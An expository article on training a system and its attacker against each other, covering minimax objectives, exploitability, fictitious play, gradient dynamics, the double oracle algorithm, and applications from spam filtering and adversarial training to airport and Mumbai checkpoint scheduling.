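# Training a System and Its Attacker Against Each Other: Convergence and Missed Attacks in Security Design

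## What does it mean to improve a system and its attacker together?

A designer can strengthen a system by testing it against an attacker that also improves. The attacker, which may be a person, a search program or a trained model, looks for inputs or actions that make the system fail. The designer changes the system to withstand them, the attacker searches the changed system for new failures, and the cycle repeats for as long as the budget allows. Researchers have used this method on computer networks, spam filters, image classifiers, Go programs and language models. Specialists in evolutionary computing call it competitive co-evolution. Machine-learning researchers usually call it adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks generated against it. Game theorists treat it as a game between two players with opposed interests.

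Training a system against an attacker differs from ordinary testing because the tests keep changing. Once a system passes a fixed test suite, the designer learns nothing by running it again. An attacker that learns can keep producing failures for as long as it can find them, but it is hard to know whether it will find all the ones that matter.

### The loop as a procedure

Most versions come down to five steps.

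1. Fix a threat model: the stated list of what the attacker may know about the system, what it may change and what it aims at.
2. Search for attacks on the current system, within the limits of the threat model.
3. Score each attack by the harm it does, on a scale the designer has chosen.
4. Change the system so that the worst attacks stop working: retrain the model, patch the code, move the guards.
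5. Go back to step 2 and let the attacker learn again, now against the changed system.

The threat model determines what any later success can mean. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) first defines, for each image, the set of changes an attacker may make. In the paper's experiments, the attacker may shift each pixel by up to a small fixed amount. If the classifier's loss stays small for every change in the set, no allowed attack fools it. This guarantee doesn't cover changes outside the set, such as rotating the image.

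A threat model also has to fit what the attacker is trying to achieve. A spammer can change a message only so much before it no longer sells anything. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues therefore treat the limits on an attacker as something to work out for each application.

The five steps don't specify how long each side works before the other responds. In alternating rounds, one side stays fixed while the other improves. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (O'Reilly, Toutouh and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm of this type for network defence, with one population of small attack programs and one of defence programs. Each round, the algorithm selects the more successful attacks, mutates and recombines them, and tests the results against the current defences. A new attack replaces the worst old one if it does better. The algorithm then improves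 the defences against the updated attacks. Testing every attack against every defence takes N² contests for populations of size N, and each contest may need a full simulation, so designers often run fewer and accept noisier scores.

In simultaneous training, both sides change throughout a single run. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) describe their method in *Generative Adversarial Nets* as simultaneous, but their program alternates between two neural networks, training one for a step or a few and then the other for a step. Training one network to completion before each step of the other would take far too much computation. Simultaneous training differs from alternating rounds mostly in how long each turn lasts.

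Sometimes the designer must commit first, and the attacker responds after seeing what the designer chose. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes two systems based on this model. ARMOR schedules road checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport, and IRIS assigns armed air marshals to American flights. Both assume that the attacker watches the routine for a while before picking a target. A company that ships a product is in a similar position, because attackers can take their time studying it after release.

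### The objective and its vocabulary

Write $d$ for a design, $a$ for an attack that the threat model allows, and $L(d,a)$ for the designer's loss when the two meet. The designer wants

$$\min_{d}\ \max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(d,a)\big],$$

where the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance, such as which email or image happens to arrive. The formula reads from the inside out. For any given design, the attacker finds the attack that hurts most; the designer then picks the design for which that worst attack hurts least. Mądry and colleagues point out that the inner problem is just the problem of attacking a given model, and the outer one the problem of training a robust model. They trace formulations of this kind back to the statistician Abraham Wald.

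Each side's result depends on the other's choices, but each controls only its own. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) therefore treats this type of training as a game, whose solution is a Nash equilibrium, rather than as an ordinary search for a minimum.

A best response is the strategy that does best against a given, fixed opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other, so that neither side gains by changing its own alone. In a zero-sum game, where one side's loss is exactly the other's gain, and where both may randomise over finitely many options, an equilibrium always exists and every equilibrium gives the same expected loss. That number is the value of the game, $v^*$. Exploitability is then the extra damage that a best-responding attacker can do to a particular design:

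$$\text{exploitability}(d) = \max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(d,a)\big] - v^*.$$

It is zero exactly when the design is an equilibrium strategy.

### Two components and one lock

Suppose a system has two components. A breach of A costs the designer 3, a breach of B costs 1, and the budget stretches to hardening only one of them. Hardening always works, and the attacker gets one attempt at one component. The designer's losses are:

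| | Attacker goes for A | Attacker goes for B |
|---|---|---|
| Designer hardens A | 0 | 1 |
| Designer hardens B | 3 | 0 |

If the designer must make one fixed choice that the attacker can learn, hardening A is better. The attacker then goes for B and the designer concedes 1, whereas hardening B would concede 3. But hardening A and attacking B is not an equilibrium. If the attacker always went for B, the designer would do better to harden B. The attacker would then switch to A, the designer would go back to hardening A, and the attacker would return to B, so their choices would cycle through all four boxes of the table.

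Now suppose the designer hardens A with probability $p$ and B otherwise, and keeps the outcome secret. The expected loss is $3(1-p)$ from an attack on A and $p$ from an attack on B. The attacker chooses the target with the larger expected loss, so the designer does best by making the two equal, which happens at $p = 3/4$. The expected loss is then 0.75 whichever target the attacker chooses, a quarter less than with the best fixed choice.

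The attacker also has to get its odds right. If it attacks A with probability $q$, a designer who hardens A loses $1-q$ on average, and one who hardens B loses $3q$. These are equal at $q = 1/4$, so in equilibrium the attacker targets B, the less valuable component, three times in four. B is also the component the designer usually leaves open. Neither side can improve on 0.75, so that is the value of the game. Always hardening A has an exploitability of 0.25. Tossing a fair coin is worse, with an exploitability of 0.75, because an attacker who goes for A then gains 1.5 on average.

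### Secret draws, and products that cannot make them

The designer in this example could publish the three-in-four rule without losing anything, as long as each day's draw stayed secret. If the attacker could see which component the designer had hardened that day, it would gain 1 on three days out of four and 3 on the fourth, an average of 1.5. The designer would then have done better never to randomise.

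It is hard to keep the location of the protection secret in a shipped product, because anyone can buy a copy and inspect it or practise on it until an attack works. Choosing the location at random again for each attempt does not solve this if attackers can try as often as they like. If the designer leaves A open one time in four, an attacker who keeps trying A has about a 94% chance of getting in at least once in ten tries. If A were always hardened, an equally persistent attacker could never get more than B.

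Studies of machine-learning defences support this arithmetic. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) states its main result in its title and recommends avoiding randomness wherever possible.

 

An attacker can also work out that a defence is random and allow for it. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) simulates an attacker who submits each probe several times and discards those that get inconsistent answers. This filtering raised the attack's measured effectiveness by 16.7%. Patrols avoid this problem because failure has serious consequences for the attacker, so someone who runs into the dog unit does not come back to try the other terminal.

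Committing first does not hurt the designer in a finite zero-sum game, because the Stackelberg and Nash solutions coincide, as Korzhyk and colleagues note. But the deployed patrol games are not zero-sum. An attacker may care about a target's propaganda value or the cost of mounting the attack, which hardly affect the defender. Committing first can then be an advantage. In one of Korzhyk and colleagues' small examples, a player gets 1 at the only equilibrium when both players move simultaneously, but gets 2.5 by publicly committing to a fair coin toss between two options, provided that an indifferent opponent breaks the tie in that player's favour.

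### When nobody can compute the best response

In the two-component game, the attacker can find its best response by comparing two numbers. Go has roughly 10^170 decision points, too many for any computer to search. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) therefore train an attacker to approximate the best response. They hold the defender's strategy fixed, which makes this an ordinary single-player learning problem, and measure how much the attacker wins after training.

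In two games small enough for the true figure to be computed exactly, the attackers recovered between 86% and nearly 100% of it. The same experiments show why ordinary opponents are a poor test of an agent. One poker agent lost about 0.7 per game to a strong general player, but more than 2 per game, averaged over the two seats, to attackers trained specifically against it.

A trained attacker can still miss a large share of the available winnings. Timbers and colleagues tested theirs in a simplified form of two-player Texas hold'em. Against a player who always calls, it found 69% of the available winnings, while an older method built on poker knowledge found 99%. Against a player who acts at random, the trained attacker found 99% and the older method 65%. Any one attacker's winnings are therefore a lower bound on exploitability, and how far the true value lies above that bound depends on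 how well the attacker's search method suits the defender's particular weakness.

### Sorting networks, spam and counterfeits

*Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (Hillis, 1990) describes an early and still very clear example. Hillis searched for short sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of compare-and-swap steps that put any 16 numbers in order. He bred populations of 65,536 candidates, scored them on test cases, and got a network of 65 steps, compared with 60 for the best known. Two things held the search back. Once a decent network had spread through the population, networks had to get worse before they could improve further. And after a few generations, nearly every surviving network passed most of the tests, so their scores barely differed.

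Hillis then let the tests evolve too. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 test cases, and it scored a point for every case that its opposing network failed to sort. Parasites that exposed a flaw shared by many networks tended to score well, which kept the population of networks from settling on that flaw, and little testing went to cases that every network passed. The best network now took 61 steps. This comparison uses only the best result from each method, and Hillis called the findings preliminary. He could also test a network completely, which few security designers can do with their systems. A network that correctly sorts every sequence of zeros and ones will sort any input, so 65,536 tests are enough to establish whether a 16-input network works.

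*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game in which the filter and the spammer each have explicit costs. On a collection with 481 spam messages, a standard filter missed 94 when the messages were unaltered. When a simulated spammer could add up to 20 innocent-looking words to each message, the filter missed all 481. A filter that predicted the spammer's changes and allowed for them missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. This result assumes that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer plays exactly the strategy the filter expects. When the two sides kept responding to each other in the word-adding game, they never reached an equilibrium.

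The generative adversarial networks of 2014 use the same loop, but the attacker is the intended product. This attacker, called the generator, produces images, and a second network, the discriminator, estimates whether an image came from the generator or from real data. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police. In theory, if the networks can represent any function, the contest has a single solution, in which the generator matches the distribution of the real data exactly and the discriminator does no better than chance. Goodfellow and colleagues also give a warning that matters for training any attacker: a generator trained too long against an unchanging discriminator may end up producing only a handful of different outputs.

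### The hope and the doubt

In Hillis's runs, each side faced harder tests as the other improved, and nobody had to devise those tests by hand. Designers hope for the same benefit from training a system and its attacker together. O'Reilly and colleagues want to do this for computer networks, simulating the arms race to harden the design before a real attacker arrives. The method works only while the two sides stay reasonably matched. The defence has no reason to adapt to an attacker that is too weak, and no partial success to build on against one that is too strong. O'Reilly and colleagues call this failure disengagement.

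The attacker used in training may not resemble the real one, either because it searches badly within the threat model, like the poker attackers that missed a third of the winnings, or because the real attacker does something the threat model left out. Dalvi and colleagues let their simulated spammer add words or swap in synonyms, but real spammers were already breaking up telltale words with stray punctuation, and they moved on to other tricks when filters caught up. Dalvi and colleagues did not expect their method to end this. They wrote that adversaries are resourceful and unpredictable, and that filters of this kind will always need human intervention.

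## Does such a loop settle down?

If the designer and the attacker in the two-component game take turns playing a best response to each other's last move, they never settle. The designer keeps moving the protection between A, where a breach causes a loss of 3, and B, where it causes a loss of 1, and the attacker keeps attacking whichever is unprotected.

How well this loop seems to work depends on when the designer measures it. The loss is 0 just after each fix, but just after each attack it alternates between 1 and 3, averaging 2. A designer who hardened A once and never changed the system again would lose less, at 1 per attack, and one who randomised at the equilibrium odds would lose only 0.75.

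### Responding to the whole record

In 1951 Brown proposed a steadier rule, called fictitious play, in which each side plays a best response to the average of the other's past moves instead of to the last move alone.

Suppose the designer starts by hardening A and the attacker starts by attacking B. After that, both move at the same time, and each picks A when its options tie. After 100 rounds, the designer has hardened A 73 times and the attacker has attacked it 28 times. After 1,000 rounds, the counts are 755 and 276, close to the equilibrium shares of 75% and 25%. A designer who then hardened A on a random 75.5% of days would have an exploitability of 0.005.

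The moves themselves don't settle. Each player repeats the same move in runs that get longer. The designer hardens A in every round from 741 to 889, and the attacker attacks B in every round from 778 to 927. These runs overlap for 112 rounds, and the designer loses 1 in each of them. The averages improve, but unevenly. At round 889 the exploitability of the designer's average is back up to 0.03.

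Von Neumann proved in 1928 that when both sides of a finite zero-sum game may randomise, the lowest expected loss the designer can guarantee equals the highest the attacker can guarantee. Every such game therefore has an equilibrium, and Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages of fictitious play always converge to equilibrium in these games.

The two sides' average strategies may take a very long time to settle. Theorists measure progress by the gap, the total the two sides could gain by switching from their average strategies to best responses. Karlin conjectured in 1959 that after $t$ rounds the gap shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{t}$. At that rate, a hundred times as many rounds would cut the gap tenfold. The two-component game obeys this rate. Swapping the attacker's two columns gives a loss table with 1 and 3 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and *Fast Convergence of Fictitious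 Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (2019) proves the rate for such games when ties are broken by a fixed rule.

The conjecture is false in general. Daskalakis and Pan found the first exception (*A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, 2014), but it works only if someone keeps breaking ties in the most harmful way. Wang removed that condition (*Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, 2025) with a game of ten options per side, in which the gap shrinks no faster than $t^{-1/3}$. For every whole number $k \ge 2$, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono constructed a game in which the gap shrinks as $t^{-1/k}$ (*Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, 2026). Their game for $k=8$ has 76 options per side, and cutting its gap tenfold takes 100 million times as many rounds. These games were designed as worst cases, but 76 options is not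 many for a security problem.

### Low regret and endless motion

Fictitious play is one of many rules whose averages converge. A short argument shows this for a large family of them, called no-regret rules. A side's regret is how much better it would have done, on average, with the best single fixed strategy in hindsight. A no-regret rule drives this amount to zero or below, whatever the opponent does.

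Let $\bar d$ and $\bar a$ be the average strategies of the designer and the attacker after some number of rounds, $\bar L$ the average loss over those rounds, and $r_D$ and $r_A$ the two regrets. By the definition of regret,

$$\max_a L(\bar d,a) - r_A \;=\; \bar L \;=\; \min_d L(d,\bar a) + r_D .$$

The minimum on the right cannot exceed the value of the game, because $\bar a$ is only one of the attacker's possible strategies. The exploitability of $\bar d$ is therefore at most $r_D + r_A$. If both regrets go to zero, so does the exploitability of the average. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) credits this link between regret and averages to Freund and Schapire (1999).

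The argument assumes that the loss of an average strategy equals the average of the strategies' losses. This holds if "average" means drawing one of the past strategies at random, but it fails if a designer averages the weights of several neural networks, because the resulting network may behave like none of them. To use the theorem, the designer has to keep the old versions and draw among them at random. A persistent attacker can then keep trying until a version vulnerable to the attack comes up.

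Regret also doesn't show whether the players have stopped moving. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a family of rules called "follow the regularized leader". Each side plays the strategy that would have done best so far, after subtracting a penalty that keeps it from jumping to an extreme. In the continuous-time version, regret falls as $1/t$, faster than the discrete version can guarantee. Yet if the game has an equilibrium in which both sides use all their options, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often.

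The proof uses two properties of the motion. First, the motion preserves volume in the space of accumulated payoffs, so a cloud of starting points can never shrink to a single point. Second, a quantity similar to a distance from equilibrium stays constant along each path, so the players cannot keep moving away from equilibrium either. The two-component game meets the condition because both sides use both options in equilibrium. Mertikopoulos and colleagues conclude that, in zero-sum games, rules of this family can settle only if the game has a single equilibrium and no player randomises in it.

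### Gradient steps on the smallest example

Neural networks learn by small gradient steps instead of jumping to a best response. The standard test case is $f(x,y)=xy$, where the designer chooses $x$ to make $f$ small and the attacker chooses $y$ to make it large. The only equilibrium is $x=y=0$. If both step at the same time with step size $\eta$, then

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta x_t .$$

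Squaring both and adding them cancels the cross terms and leaves $(1+\eta^2)(x_t^2+y_t^2)$. Every round therefore multiplies the distance from equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. With $\eta=0.1$, the distance grows by half a percent per round, or about 1.64-fold in 100 rounds. With smaller steps, the loop still spirals outward, but more slowly.

If the attacker moves after seeing the designer's new $x$, the quantity $x^2+y^2-\eta xy$ never changes. The pair $(x, y)$ then circles the equilibrium at a nearly constant distance, much as the two sides of the two-component game cycle around the table.

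The extragradient method adds a look ahead. Both sides take a trial step, compute the gradient at the trial point, go back to where they started, and take the real step using that gradient. On $xy$ this gives

$$x_{t+1}=(1-\eta^2)x_t-\eta y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=(1-\eta^2)y_t+\eta x_t ,$$

and each round multiplies the squared distance by $1-\eta^2+\eta^4$. With $\eta=0.1$ that is 0.9901, so after 100 rounds the distance is about 0.61 of its initial value. Each side has responded to where the other is heading, and that turns the outward spiral into an inward one.

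Looking ahead requires two gradients per step. The optimistic gradient method gets a similar effect from one by stepping along twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which is what the next gradient would be if the last change repeated. On $xy$, with the same step size, it also reaches about 0.61 after 100 rounds. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) reviews results showing that both methods converge in zero-sum games, while several variants of multiplicative weights, a popular rule that shifts probability towards options that have done well, do not.

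Regularisation changes the game. Adding $\frac{\lambda}{2}x^2-\frac{\lambda}{2}y^2$ to $xy$ penalises both sides for moving away from zero. With $\lambda=\eta$, ordinary simultaneous steps on the new game produce exactly the extragradient update above. The penalty doesn't move the equilibrium in this game, but it usually does in others. In the two-component game, a penalty for moving away from even odds would pull the designer from 75% towards 50%, where exploitability is 0.75. The designer can reduce this shift by weakening the penalty over time, but that also weakens the damping.

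### Making the final version converge

The average iterate is the average of all the strategies in a run, and the last iterate is the strategy in use at the end. A designer who ships the final model needs the last iterate to be good. Much of the theory of the past two years concerns how much harder it is to get a good last iterate than a good average iterate.

Whether such a loop settles down depends on what each side can observe. In the hardest setting, each side learns only the payoff of the move it just made, knows nothing else about its opponent, and must work alone. An outside attacker who sees only whether an attempt succeeded is in this position. *The Harder Path* (2026) proves that under these conditions no method can guarantee that the last iterate approaches equilibrium faster than $T^{-1/4}$ after $T$ rounds, although the average of the iterates can reach $T^{-1/2}$. At these rates,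 cutting the error tenfold takes 10,000 times as many rounds for the last iterate and 100 times as many for the average.

In the two-component game, the difficulty arises because good play by one side slows the other side's learning. When the designer hardens A exactly three times in four, A and B are equally good targets, and the attacker learns nothing by comparing them. Near those odds, the difference between them is too small to detect in a reasonable number of attempts.

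Cai and colleagues (2025) found a way to turn a method with good averages into one with a good last iterate. Both sides play close to the running average of the method's outputs and use the resulting payoffs to compute the next output. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) extends the idea to a wider class of strategy sets and reaches the $T^{-1/4}$ rate, up to slowly growing factors. If each side can also see the other's move, as a designer with good logs often can, *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence* improves the last-iterate rate to $T^{-1/2}$. But these results cover games in which the loss is linear in each side's strategy, as it is in the two-component game and in $xy$.

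### Why neural networks fall outside the theorems

The classical guarantees also cover losses that are convex in the designer's choice and concave in the attacker's. Such a loss is bowl-shaped as the design varies against a fixed attack, and dome-shaped as the attack varies against a fixed design. If the strategy sets are bounded, an equilibrium always exists and gradient methods can approximate it efficiently. A neural network's loss has neither shape, because it can rise and fall many times as the weights or the attack change.

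Without these shapes, an equilibrium may not exist. In *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020) give an example in which each side chooses a number between 0 and 1 and the loss is $(x-y)^2$. The designer wants to match the attacker's number, while the attacker wants to avoid a match, so no pair of fixed choices is stable. They prove that even deciding whether such a game has an approximate equilibrium is NP-hard. A fast general method for doing so would therefore also give fast methods for thousands of other problems, which computer scientists believe don't exist.

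Adversarial training can fail to settle even for a linear classifier. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) examines features that are informative but weak. Suppose a feature averages +0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other, and the attacker may shift it by 0.3. If the classifier puts positive weight on the feature, the attacker moves the averages to −0.2 and +0.2. The retrained classifier flips the sign of its weight, the attacker pushes the other way, and the classifier flips back. Balcan and colleagues prove that with many such features and enough regularisation, the classifier never converges. The game still has an equilibrium, in which the classifier ignores these features. Training does find a robust classifier if the designer minimises a loss that directly includes the formula for the worst attack.

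Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, argue that the right target here is a local minimax point rather than a Nash equilibrium, because in adversarial training the designer commits to a model before the attacker responds. At a local minimax point, no small change to the attack does more harm, and no small change to the design helps once the attacker has made its best small adjustment in reply.

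One of their examples is $f(x,y)=-x^2+5xy-y^2$. If the attacker stayed at $y=0$, the designer would gain by moving $x$ away from 0, so the origin is not even a local Nash equilibrium. But the attacker would respond with $y=2.5x$, raising the loss to $5.25x^2$, so a designer who expects this response stays at 0.

This example also shows why it can help to let the attacker learn faster. If both sides take very small gradient steps at the same rate, they circle the origin, but they spiral into it if the attacker's rate is at all higher. Jin and colleagues prove that as the attacker's speed advantage grows without limit, the stable resting points of gradient training are exactly the local minimax points, apart from degenerate cases. The game $xy$ is degenerate because it has no curvature in the attacker's variable, so the pair keeps circling however fast the attacker learns.

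The best overall design may not be a resting point of the loop. One example is $f(x,y)=0.2xy-\cos y$, with $y$ in a range that includes only the peaks near $\pi$ and $-\pi$. At $x=0$, the attacks at these two peaks are equally harmful. Lowering $x$ weakens the attack near $\pi$ and strengthens the one near $-\pi$, and raising $x$ does the opposite, so $x=0$ is the best design. But a loop that trains against only one of the attacks at a time has a nonzero gradient there, which moves it away from $x=0$.

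### How hard it is to find even a local solution

Instead of the best solution, a designer might settle for a system and attacker where neither side can do much better by changing slightly. Daskalakis and colleagues show that, for smooth losses, such a pair always exists if the allowed change is small enough, but finding one is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but no known fast general algorithm, such as finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary game. If an algorithm can only query the loss and its gradient, the number of queries it needs can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

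Their proof assumed that the options open to one side depend on what the other chooses. Typical threat models don't work this way, since the amount by which the attacker may shift each pixel is the same whatever the network's weights are. Even without this assumption, the problem remains PPAD-hard, as Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, and still requires exponentially many queries, as Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) proved in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*.

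Ordinary minimisation is much easier. Even when the loss isn't convex, gradient descent finds an approximate resting point in a number of steps that does not grow exponentially with the dimension. Each sufficiently small step lowers the loss, so the loss measures progress. When one side descends and the other ascends, there is no such measure, and the pair can keep moving forever without settling. The hardness theorems rule out an efficient method that is guaranteed to work for all smooth losses, but they concern worst-case functions, so they don't rule out success on a particular network.

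### Equilibria that exist only with randomisation

A classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input may have no equilibrium to converge to. Pinot and colleagues proved this in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) for the case where the attacker is also deterministic. Their result depends on assuming that the attacker changes an input only when doing so would alter the prediction. Balcan and colleagues assume an attacker who changes the input whether or not the prediction would change, as in standard adversarial training, and their game does have a deterministic equilibrium.

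*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) lets both sides randomise. In its example, half of the data are negatives at position 0, and the rest are positives, split equally between −1 and +1. The attacker may move any point by up to 1. One classifier labels only points to the left of −½ as positive, and the other labels only points to the right of +½ as positive. The attacker can make either classifier wrong on every point by moving all the positives to 0 and the negatives to the side that classifier labels positive.

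If the designer tosses a fair coin to choose between the two classifiers for each input, the attacker must move each negative left or right without knowing which classifier is in use. The attacker then fails half the time on the negatives, and the overall error falls from 1 to ¾. If the attacker always moved them right, the designer could always use the first classifier and reduce the error to ½, so the attacker has to toss a coin too. When both do, neither can gain by changing strategy.

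In this example, mixing helps a designer who has only these two classifiers. A third classifier that labeled every point negative would have an error of ½ under any attack, which is lower than the coin toss's.

Meunier and colleagues proved that if both sides can randomise, and the loss is bounded and meets a mild continuity condition, the game has approximate equilibria as close to exact as one likes. An exact equilibrium exists under further conditions, for instance if the designer chooses among finitely many classifiers. They also trained mixtures of neural networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Under attack, the mixtures beat ordinary adversarial training by more than one percentage point. A mixture of two took about four times as long to train, and a mixture of four about twelve times. They kept the better of two runs for each setup and said it was difficult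 to draw precise conclusions.

The designer may know that a mixed equilibrium exists but still have no way to compute it. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) points out that several algorithms for finding mixed equilibria assume no limits on either side's choices, whereas this game is defined by the limit on the attacker's changes.

A designer may also be able to avoid randomising when the classifier is in use. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proposes drawing the random choices once in advance, building a classifier from each draw, and taking a majority vote. If the number of draws grows with the logarithm of the number of the attacker's options, then with high probability the vote's loss under attack is close to that of the original randomised classifier. The resulting classifier is fixed but larger than any in the original set.

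### Settling down and being secure

A loop has converged when the system and its attacker stop changing. The system's security depends on the worst loss that any allowed attack can cause, so a loop can converge while the system is still insecure.

Suppose the two-component game gains a third component, C, whose breach causes a loss of 10. The attacker in the loop only tries small variations on attacks it already knows, all of which land on A or B. Fictitious play then brings the averages to the same equilibrium as before, with an expected loss of 0.75, but anyone who thinks of attacking C gets 10 every time because the designer never hardens it. A designer that knew about C would harden it about 77% of the time and A the rest, and would lose 2.31 on average. The loop has therefore converged to a poor local solution, which its measurements don't show.

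Jin and colleagues analyze a milder version of the problem, in which the attacker always finds an attack within $\varepsilon$ of the worst one. Gradient training of the design then approaches a resting point of the worst-case loss. The bound on the remaining error has one term that shrinks as training continues and another, proportional to $\varepsilon$, that only a better attacker can reduce. The result does not guarantee that the resting point is a good one.

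A loop that never settles can also greatly reduce the damage from attacks. In the endless cycle of best responses over components A and B, suppose that each time the designer returns to a component, it also permanently halves the loss from a breach there, perhaps by keeping less data on it. The attacker still switches to whichever component is open, and the designer still follows. The successive losses are now 1, 3, 0.5, 1.5, 0.25 and 0.75. Neither side's choices ever converge, but each full cycle does half as much damage as the one before.

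## Do past opponents and populations stop the cycling?

The two-component loop cycles because each side responds only to its opponent's latest move. Once the designer moves the protection to B, the loop keeps no record that attacks on A used to work. Fictitious play keeps a running average of past moves. A designer can instead keep the past opponents and calculate how much weight to give each one.

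### The double oracle algorithm

*Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) proposed a way to do this for games with too many options to write down. In one example, a robot must plan a path while an adversary places sensors along the way. The method is called double oracle because it uses two search procedures, or oracles, one for each side. Each oracle finds a best response to the other side's current strategy.

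1. Start with a short list of options for each side.
2. Solve the small game that contains only the listed options.
3. Search all of the designer's options, listed or not, for a best response to the attacker's equilibrium mix. Do the same for the attacker against the designer's mix.
4. If either search finds an option that beats the result of the small game, add it to that side's list and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

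Suppose a system has four components, A, B, C and D, whose breaches cause losses of 6, 4, 3 and 1. The designer can harden one of them, and hardening always works. Both lists start with only A.

| Round | Designer can harden | Attacker can target | Loss in the small game | Attacker's best response | Designer's best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 0 | B, raising the loss to 4 | A, leaving it at 0 |
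| 2 | A | A, B | 4 | B, leaving it at 4 | B, cutting it to 0 |
| 3 | A, B | A, B | 2.4 | C, raising it to 3 | A or B, leaving it at 2.4 |
| 4 | A, B | A, B, C | 3 | C, leaving it at 3 | C, cutting it to 0 |
| 5 | A, B, C | A, B, C | 8/3 | nothing better | nothing better |

In round 3, the designer hardens A 60% of the time and B 40%, so an attack on either causes an expected loss of 2.4. C is never hardened, and an attack there causes a loss of 3. In round 4, the attacker therefore always attacks C, and the designer adds C to its own list. The designer then hardens A, B and C with probabilities 5/9, 1/3 and 1/9. The expected loss is now the same wherever the attacker strikes, because 6 × 4/9, 4 × 2/3 and 3 × 8/9 all equal 8/3.

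D never appears in either list. The designer never hardens D but loses only 1 if it is attacked, so the attacker does better elsewhere. The attacker's mix in round 5 is 2/9, 1/3 and 4/9, and a designer who hardened D would lose 4 on average against this mix.

When the algorithm stops, each side's mix is a best response to the other's among all options, including the unlisted ones, so the two mixes are an equilibrium of the full game. In a finite game the algorithm must eventually stop, though in the worst case it lists every option first. Designers hope it will list far fewer. *Layered Graph Security Games* describes this hope as never adding weak strategies to the small game, and *Contested Route Planning* (2025) notes that equilibria on real-world graphs often use relatively few pure strategies, which is why its method still uses double oracle.

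The searches also help the designer decide when to stop. The attacker's best response gives the most that the designer's current mix can lose, so the value of the game cannot be higher than that. The designer's best response gives a lower limit in the same way. After round 3, the designer knows that the value lies between 2.4 and 3, and can stop there if that range is narrow enough.

### When the search misses an attack

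Now suppose the attacker's search overlooks C. In round 3 it finds nothing better than A or B, so the algorithm stops and reports a loss of 2.4. This makes the design look better than the best possible one, which guarantees a loss of at most 8/3. A real attacker who tries C can cause a loss of 3, but the designer can't tell this from the run.

A designer who knows how much the searches can miss can still bound the damage. Say the attacker's search always comes within $\varepsilon$ of the worst attack, the designer's search comes within $\delta$ of the best defence, and the algorithm stops when the small game has value $w$. The worst attack on the final mix then costs at most $w+\varepsilon$. The designer's true best response to the attacker's mix costs at least $w-\delta$, and it cannot cost more than the value of the full game, $v^*$. So

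$$w-\delta \le v^* \quad\text{and}\quad \text{exploitability} \le (w+\varepsilon)-v^* \le \varepsilon+\delta .$$

In the example, the search misses by 0.6, and the exploitability is 1/3. *Solving Zero-sum Games using Best Response Oracles with Applications to Search Games* (2017) gives a similar result. If a search comes within a known factor of the best response, efficient algorithms can find strategies for both sides that are within that factor of optimal.

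These bounds are useful only if someone knows $\varepsilon$, and usually nobody does for a trained attacker. For example, nobody could have told from the training score of Timbers and colleagues' poker attacker how much it was missing.

### Checkpoints on Mumbai's roads

After the 2008 attacks on Mumbai, the city's police began scheduling a limited number of road checkpoints. *A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs* (Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues, 2011) models the problem as a game on the street map. The attacker picks a route from the coast to one of several targets, and the police pick which streets to block. The attacker gains the target's value if the route avoids every checkpoint, and nothing otherwise.

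An earlier program, RANGER, saved computation by adding up the chance of a checkpoint on each street along a route. This overstates protection when two checkpoints can fall on the same route, because the police can catch an attacker only once. In a small example with two checkpoints, RANGER calculated that its plan would stop 80% of attacks on the more valuable target, but no schedule that fits the plan can stop more than 60%. On a map of 45 junctions, its schedules were worse than optimal in 90% of trials. The average shortfall was 215, compared with an average target value of 500.

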